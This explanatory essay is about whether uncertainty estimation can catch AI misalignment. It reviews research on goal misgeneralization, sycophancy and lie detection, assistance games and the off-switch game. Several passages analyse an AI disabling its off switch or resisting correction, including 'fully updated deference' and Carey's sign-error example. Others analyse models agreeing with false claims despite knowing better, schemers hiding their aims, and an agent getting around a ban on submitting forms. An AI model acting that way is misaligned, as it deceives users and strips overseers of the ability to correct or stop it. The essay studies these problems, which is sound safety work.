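average of (output − target)² = (average output − target)² + average of (output − average output)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the system is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the outputs scatter around their own average. The engineer can compute the variance without knowing the right answer because the target does not appear in it, but for the same reason it does not measure how far off the system is on average. Both points also apply to disagreement within an ensemble, which is an estimate of variance.

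Take two systems whose target is 0. System A always outputs 1. System B outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of one copy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance between copies | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean squared error after averaging 16 independent copies | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Averaging 16 copies divides the variance by 16 but does not change the bias. An operator who watched for disagreement among the copies would stop system B and let system A run. The figure of 0.06 holds only if the copies' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging 16 copies of system B would reduce its error only to 0.34.

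Whether a wrong goal counts as bias or variance depends on whether an engineer samples one network repeatedly or trains new ones. Repeated samples from one network share the wrong goal it learned, so the error is bias. If newly trained networks learn different goals, the error is variance, and an ensemble could reveal it. So an ensemble fails to reveal a wrong goal only when separate training runs tend to learn the same one.

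### The Hot Mess of AI

How current models' errors divide is a question for experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a fixed model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into bias and variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

System A scores 0 and system B scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a version of the formula for probabilities, in which the error is the average of −ln p and p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose there are two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next. The error is 1.20 nats. The two runs average to 0.5 (the paper averages logarithms), and the error of that average, 0.69 nats, is the bias. The other 0.51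 nats are variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42. If both runs had given 0.1, the error would have been 2.30 nats, all of it bias.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but are now well behind newer models. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs of real software bugs (SWE-bench), which were checked with unit tests. Other questions concerned conduct relevant to AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some of these had no single right answer, so for those the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

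Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and in every model. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half of attempts, though accuracy was about the same. Raising a model's reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

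Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions, while on the hardest questions their errors were as inconsistent as smaller models' or more so (these results were noisy). Small networks were also trained to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent, though the survey measured only opinions.

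The results of the ensembling test match the table above. The researchers sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, and bias did not change.

In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The paper also describes another possible source of failure, a badly specified training objective. It divides bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what developers intended. The second part was negligible in these experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that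 this second part would come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly, and they recommend more work on problems such as reward hacking.

### Objections to the measure

The paper drew a lot of criticism, beginning with its definition of incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which doesn't show how large the error is. A system with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is nearly flawless, yet it scores 99.9% incoherent. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. Skilled play can also look incoherent, because a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. A co-author conceded that the word had caused confusion and that the paper measures only whether errors are consistent across samples.

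Other critics argued that the experiments do not establish the conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but leaves another explanation open. A short argument may make only one or two of the answer options plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied errors in any model because of how the questions are built.

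Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look up a fact that would have shown the danger. Or it may have all the relevant information and still do harm because its training left it with the wrong priorities. One critic proposed separating these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for information, and counting the failures that remain. Nobody seems to have run this test on the paper's data. Uncertainty estimation is most likely to help when the agent is missing a fact.

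Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor who had proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, disagreed that the framework leaves out scheming, in which a system hides its aims until it can act on them. He argued that a schemer's failures count as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers did not want. That classification is correct, but a schemer that gives the right answers during testing would add neither bias nor variance to the measurements, so the experiments cannot show how common such systems are or will be.

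### If most failures are variance

If the paper is right about the models it tested, methods that compare several samples would catch a larger share of failures on long tasks than on short ones, which would help reliability. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them. An operator could still sample several plans before carrying any out, and hold back when they differ.

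The remaining risk may still be large, because a monitor that caught every inconsistent failure would miss the consistent ones, where a wrong goal would show up.

A consistent error that is small at each step can also dominate the final outcome, because it accumulates. Imagine a system that takes 10,000 steps, each with an independent random error of variance 1 and a constant error of 0.1 in one direction. At each step, 99% of the squared error is variance. Over the whole task, the random errors largely cancel out and leave a total of about 100, while the constant errors add up to 1,000, so almost all of the squared error in the final outcome is bias. The models in the paper instead became less consistent in their outcomes over longer tasks. But a low share of bias in short tests would not rule out steady drift toward a bad result.

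### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, and only reaching the coin earned a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

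The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the network had learned to go right.

Success rates can make the pursuit of a wrong goal look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, mostly by running into it on its way. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

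Langosco and colleagues report the same behavior across training runs with different random seeds. An ensemble of such agents would therefore agree about going right, and the failure would count as bias even by the stricter standard of retraining. There was, however, a possible disagreement within each agent, between the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, whereas the critic valued the wall itself. A monitor comparing the two could have raised an alarm at the wall, but not at the coin, because neither responded to it.

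More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later found them anywhere. Both remedies require developers to guess in advance which feature of the training levels might mislead the agent.

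### What an ideal learner would conclude

A defender of uncertainty estimation can reasonably reply that the training levels left the goal ambiguous, so a learner that accounted for this would have been uncertain, and an uncertainty threshold would have stopped it. On this view, the agent did not actually know the goal, and the fault lies with a training method that hid its ignorance.

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about what earns the reward, touching the coin or reaching the right end of the level. Both predict the same reward in every training level, so the evidence never favors either. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, it still has 0.5 for each after 100,000 levels. In a level with the coin in the middle, the hypotheses imply different routes, and the learner has one bit of epistemic uncertainty about which to take. If it saw a single level in which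 the reward arrived at a coin in the middle, the probability of the right-end hypothesis would drop to zero.

This is correct about an ideal learner, so goal misgeneralization is a partial exception to the claim that misalignment involves no ignorance. But the result depends on the prior. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.99 for "reach the right end" also keeps that probability, which leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Neural networks tend to behave like this second learner, because training favors features that are simple or that give frequent feedback.

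Ordinary training also discards hypotheses more slowly than the arithmetic implies. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, so many training mazes counted against "go to the corner". The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

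In one variant, an outsider couldn't tell even what the developers intended. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training data doesn't show whether color or shape defined the goal, so only a wide posterior is justified here.

After training, developers should have a wide posterior over the goals their agent might have, but the agent itself may pursue one of those goals without hesitation. Some designs try to address this by building the uncertainty into the agent's own decisions, so that it treats its reward as evidence about what people want.

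A theorem about honesty shows how long the developers' uncertainty can last. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and is trained to answer questions about the weather. The developers can grade its answers about those measurements, but they also want to ask about sunshine, which nobody measured. A system that reports its best estimate of everything would fit this training, and so would one that gives whatever answer the graders would mark as correct. Both earn full marks as long as the graders make no mistakes.

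Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof doesn't rule out strategies that make honesty likely, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's internals. The second system doesn't have to lack any knowledge. It could have an accurate, well-calibrated picture of both the weather and its graders, and use what it knows about the graders to choose its answers.

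### Training hypotheses to disagree

If the members of an ordinary ensemble all interpret the data the same way, developers can try to train models that interpret it differently. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) starts from the principle that belief should cover every hypothesis that fits the training data. Ensembles fail to do this, the paper observes, because each member has the same preference for simple functions. In one X-ray dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. Every classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which makes them all unreliable for untreated patients.

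Their method, DivDis, has two stages. The first trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must label the training data correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence on a second, unlabeled set of images from the new setting. Requiring opposite answers would be worse, because a head that reversed another's answers would rely on the same features. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

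The researchers tested this on bird photographs, using a training set in which every waterbird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

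In the middle row, labels alone barely helped the ordinary ensemble, because neither of its members had learned to recognize the birds independently of the background. Disagreement between members helped only when training had produced it. DivDis, with four labels from the new setting, also beat two other methods that used 128 labels.

DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity portraits, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. But that method's settings were tuned using group labels, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

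The method's requirements limit what it can do about misalignment. It needs examples from the new setting, labeled or not, on which the competing hypotheses make different predictions. Developers can photograph a duck on land, but for an advanced agent, the situation where the hypotheses differ might be its first real chance to act without supervision, which is hard to sample in advance and hard to imitate convincingly. Someone must also be able to tell which head is right. And with only a few heads, the intended goal may not be among them, which is the same missing-hypothesis problem as in the clinic example.

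*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a method that needs less advance knowledge. It directs training toward levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, so developers don't have to identify the misleading goal or find the levels that expose it. But the agent must be able to train on such levels, and the reward in them must be correct. If every level available before deployment fits both the intended and the misleading goal, the paper suggests exploring other approaches, such as letting the agent ask for help.

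### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried that approach on the coin game in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next move.

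The first five measures of uncertainty came from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves, such as their entropy or the probability of the likeliest one. The agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It mostly asked after running past it, at the far wall where the coin used to be. Given the goal it had learned, nothing unusual had happened until then.

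Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector that flags unfamiliar observations. On the game's images, it did only slightly better than the five measures based on the agent's moves, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features. Yet asking the expert for help at random moments beat all five measures and roughly matched the detector. The researchers suspect that random requests worked because they brought in the expert early, before the agent had missed the coin.

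Given this comparison, the first result, the gain over playing alone, shows only that an expert is useful, not that the uncertainty estimates were a good guide to when to call one.

To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels themselves, which no developer could do in practice. Both far outperformed everything else. The policy given the game's images asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy given only the weak agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

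Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin. Training rewarded going right, so the network did not need information about the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a different way of reading the features might have found a trace of the coin, but it is consistent with the original experiment, where the critic was also insensitive to the coin. If the conclusion is right, no uncertainty estimate computed from this agent's internals could have flagged the coin, whatever formula it used.

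The group's later work gives little reason to think the coin game was a special case. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments, from grid mazes to a robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned before testing, again did surprisingly well. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract.

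In most of these environments, the agent lacked the skill for harder levels, so the results are evidence more about reliability than about wrong goals. The experts were programs that never tired or misunderstood a request, and the agents were small networks, each trained on a single game. A large language model does represent coins and most other things people care about, so its features might support a better alarm, but it can also fail in a way the coin agent could not.

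### When the knowledge is present

Language models sometimes agree with a user's false statement, a behavior called sycophancy. For example, a model might agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia when a user insists on it, even though it answers Canberra when asked directly. The model might be unable to detect that the statement is false, or it might detect this and agree anyway.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, by how strongly their output differed between true and false statements, then ranked them again using prompts in which a user expressed a correct or an incorrect opinion. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both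 rankings, far more than chance would produce.

Pandey then switched off the shared heads. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with false opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal that limits this agreement, and the model can still judge facts without them. Between two versions of a Llama model, newer training cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained, which suggests that the signal does not depend on how often a model is sycophantic.

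If this account is right, a sycophantic error does not come from a lack of knowledge, so more data about Australian cities would not correct it. A model that reliably agreed with the user would also give the same answer in every sample, so its semantic entropy would be zero.

The evidence has limits. Pandey uses "lying" for a measurable difference in activations and does not claim that the models intend to deceive. Switching off the shared heads did not have the same effect in the 70-billion-parameter models as in the small one, though other interventions on those heads did change behavior. One of the other models scored 50% on isolated statements both before and after the heads were switched off. If those were true-or-false questions, guessing would also score about 50%, so the result is little evidence of whether the model kept its knowledge. The tests also covered single replies to factual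 claims, which are far simpler than an agent pursuing a goal over many steps.

A signal of this kind could still help with monitoring. On three of the models, a probe trained to detect sycophancy could also detect false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, but on the smallest model the AUROC was only 0.61. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 and few false alarms. Such a probe would detect conflicts between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, which is different from measuring uncertainty.

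Gal's group has also worked on this problem using only the model's answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which Gal co-wrote, defines a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably has the right answer. Its detector follows a suspected lie with a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, then feeds the answers to a simple classifier. The detector was trained on one model that researchers had told to lie, but it also worked on other models and on sycophantic lies. It doesn't need an estimate of the model's uncertainty, so it can address lies, which the group's paper on semantic entropy had excluded.

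An agent's actions are harder to interpret than a model's answers. Suppose a developer bars an agent from submitting forms on outside websites, and the agent finds a way to submit one. The behavior alone does not show how uncertain the model was. The model could have misread the restriction or been unsure whether it applied, in which case an uncertainty threshold might have stopped it. Or it could have understood the restriction and treated it as an obstacle to get around. Investigators could learn more by restoring the agent to the moment before the submission and sampling its next step many times, then asking a fresh copy of the model whether the action was allowed. If the agent nearly always went ahead and the copy nearly always answered no, missing knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

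## Making the system uncertain about its objective

Developers could try to make the car that passes too close to cyclists uncertain about its goal, since estimates of uncertainty about facts do not help with this problem. If the software gave some probability to cyclists objecting to such close passes, and its choice of path depended on that probability, the car would have a reason to leave more room or to ask. This is the strongest argument that uncertainty addresses misalignment, and part of it rests on a mathematical proof.

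Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done much to develop the idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on his three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about those preferences, and it should treat human behavior as the main evidence about them.

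### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players act and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over θ, which it updates as it watches the human act.

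The robot has a fixed objective, which is to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This differs from copying the human's desires. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee. It should then help them get some without coming to want coffee itself.

Because the two players share a reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, they would be worth 1.00, or 0.04 less. A robot that recognized the lesson would then make 50 of each, worth 50, or 3.2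 more than the 90 paperclips.

A robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone cannot learn how strongly the human prefers one item to another. Someone who slightly prefers paperclips and someone who has no use for staples would both make two paperclips in every round, so the robot could not tell them apart however many rounds it observed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies this limit on how sure a robot can become of the true goal, and links it to resistance to correction. It proposes a scheme in which the human teaches and the robot interprets the lesson within a single round.

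Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a robot can choose optimally using only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ. The robot therefore uses its posterior to decide what to do, unlike a program that only prints a confidence score beside its answer.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers often write a reward function and then train a system to maximize it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the system should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training setting:

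P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average intended reward a robot would earn in training if it followed the written reward, and β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards.

The researchers tested the method on a grid of dirt and grass that a robot had to cross to reach a target. In the harder version, the written reward was based on values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer had forgotten about lava, and the training maps contained none. Any value for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so the written reward gave no evidence about that value, and the robot's posterior over it stayed as wide as its prior. The test maps were 5% lava. Robots that planned for the worst case under the posterior avoided the lava much more reliably than robots that took the written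 reward literally. They did worse when the written reward used the labels of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case was essential, as the paper's appendix explains. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and saves 2 points, and the robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth +10 or −10. A robot that maximizes average reward values the lava at 0 and takes the shortcut, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. A robot that plans for the worst case values the shortcut at −8 and goes around. Both robots have the same posterior, but its width affects only the second robot's decision.

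The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed. Their method also requires a prior that includes something close to the intended reward. If the robot perceived terrain only as color values, it probably could not represent such a reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly requires a prior over intended rewards and a practical way to approximate the posterior.

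### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can matter even to a robot that maximizes expected reward, if it can learn more before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a case where the robot can learn from a person who is able to switch it off.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it does not know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. A faultless human allows it only when U is not negative. The three choices are therefore worth:

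acting = E[U]

switching off = 0

deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Deferring is never worse than acting, because it replaces every negative value of U with 0, which cannot lower the average. It is also never worse than switching off, because none of the resulting values is below 0. The paper's main theorem is that deferring is strictly better than either alternative if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

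Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Deferring to a human who never errs has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action whenever it would be harmful. The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss that the human prevents.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

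0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring beats acting while e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.5, so the robot would do better to act. The human's decision is valuable to the robot only as information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has no reason to allow.

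The robot's tolerance for human error falls quickly as its confidence grows.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.002 |

When the system is 99% confident, a supervisor who is wrong once in 40 decisions is no longer worth consulting, although that would be a good record in many jobs. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler has poor judgment, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

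The paper derives a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² approaches zero, so does the first term, leaving only the loss from human interference. Designers cannot simply maximize the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is too uncertain is of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

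Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant's beliefs about the booking's value are spread evenly from −40 to 60, booking immediately has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If they are spread evenly from −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. Neth points out that the assistant could also mishear the answer. By a quick calculation, asking stops being worthwhile in the second case once the assistant mishears more than about 1.2% of replies.

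### Fully updated deference

A capable system could raise its own confidence by studying people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised an objection based on this possibility in response to Russell's group. MIRI calls the objection the problem of fully updated deference.

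The essay on *updated deference* argues that the system has an option missing from the simple game. It can keep running, learn what people want by observing them, and then pursue that directly. If the human in the worked example errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the human's messages and past choices, and then judge the action with an error rate of 1%. That would be worth 6.87, so a robot that maximizes the human's expected utility disables the switch. It may do so while still very uncertain, because it can foresee that it will learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the off-switch paper.

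Preventing the system from learning does not solve the problem. If human behavior carries no information about the goal, neither does a human's decision to press the switch, so the system has no reason to defer. If no observation can resolve the uncertainty, the system averages over the possible objectives, as in the lava example, and acts as if it had a single fixed one. A system unsure whether paperclips or staples are valuable might fill the universe with half of each, because that would score better on average than anything people are likely to do.

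Defenders of assistance games can reply that less deference is fine if the system has correctly learned what the human wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model can do better by acting on its inferences about the human's preferences than by following every order. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. The paper gives the example of a car that should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

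The essay accepts that a prior that reliably led to the right values would largely solve alignment. An off switch is needed because developers don't know how to write such a prior. If theirs leads to the wrong values, the system will resist correction just as a system with a fixed wrong goal would, and will also resist attempts to replace the prior. So the dispute is mainly about whether developers can trust the prior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the related point that the assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards.

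### When the prior or the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove the incentive to accept shutdown. In its example, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead, which is either 2 or 54.

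The faulty system is correctly uncertain about θ, but this does not help, because it rates the risky action highest whichever value is true. It therefore ignores instructions to take the safe action or shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and losing 50 in those games makes the average outcome negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown option does not change this, because the system still decides whether to obey.

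The same thing happens in the worked example if a programmer enters −20 as +20. The robot still gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but now assigns both a positive value, so its expected value for acting is 13. If it expects the human to err at all, it rates deferring below acting. The off-switch theorem does not cover this case because it requires correct beliefs about the human's reward.

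Forcing the system to obey a shutdown command raises the average value in Carey's game to 0.9, because the human can order the safe action and shut down any system that takes the risky one. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down. Carey also considers a reward that exactly makes up for what the system would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the system slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works despite serious errors elsewhere in the system.

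A robot's model of the human can also omit features the human cares about. Milli and colleagues found that this made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and that it could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Superfluous features in the model made the robot more obedient and did little lasting harm.

This happens because a robot of this kind never follows an order that none of its hypotheses can explain. In one of the paper's examples, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows about. The middle action is never the single best choice, whatever weights the robot gives the features. If a person orders that action for a reason outside the robot's model, the robot does something else. It could also disobey a person who presses the off switch for a reason its designers did not foresee.

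Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own model would have led to the same action. If the match is poor, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. In reply, Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Because it treats them as the same action, it predicts the human's orders perfectly throughout the trial, and afterwards it carries out the bad one every time.

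### When the human knows less than the system

An AI may not defer to a human even if its beliefs are correct and the human is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, considers an AI that is helping someone delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

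| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This second strategy is the best possible, even though the AI and the human have the same goal and the human reasons perfectly.

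Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows. When the human knows only some of it, the effects of information are hard to predict. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. The original theorem is therefore least reliable for systems that know much more than their supervisors, which are the systems people worry most about being able to switch off.

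Garber and colleagues note that the original theorem also holds only if asking the human loses no value. In the table for the off-switch game, deferring to a faultless human at 99% confidence is worth only 0.2 more than acting. If interrupting the human loses more value than that, the robot should not ask.

### Telling values from mistakes

A robot that learns from an imperfect human has to decide which actions reflect the person's values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone is not enough to tell them apart. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior. For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward.

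Three simple explanations fit whatever a person does. The person may want nothing and just happen to behave this way. The person may want to do exactly what they are doing and be acting rationally. Or the person may want the opposite and always choose the option they want least. All three predict the same behavior in every situation, so even knowing everything the person would do would not show which one is true.

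Preferring simpler explanations does not help. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is likely to be more complex than these three. It also has a mirror image, with the values and the planner both reversed, that is about equally simple. (Simplicity here is the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation, which depends somewhat on the programming language.)

In the off-switch example, suppose the robot gives equal probability to a human who always judges correctly and one who always judges incorrectly. The error rate is then 0.5, so deferring is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 1. Watching the human's choices will not change those probabilities unless the robot has independent evidence about what is good for the human.

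Designers can add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people are usually right about what they want. Such assumptions are reasonable, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and the off-switch game already relies on one. But a robot cannot confirm them by observing behavior, and it could keep a wrong one however much data it collected.

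*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a true reward to infer at all. If some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the utility function the robot is supposed to estimate does not exist. The paper still credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, because they represent it explicitly.

### Progress on larger problems

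Early assistance games were tiny. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve them that doesn't assume the human is rational. This made larger games solvable, and in them the human taught and the robot interpreted the teaching correctly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier work had around ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds.

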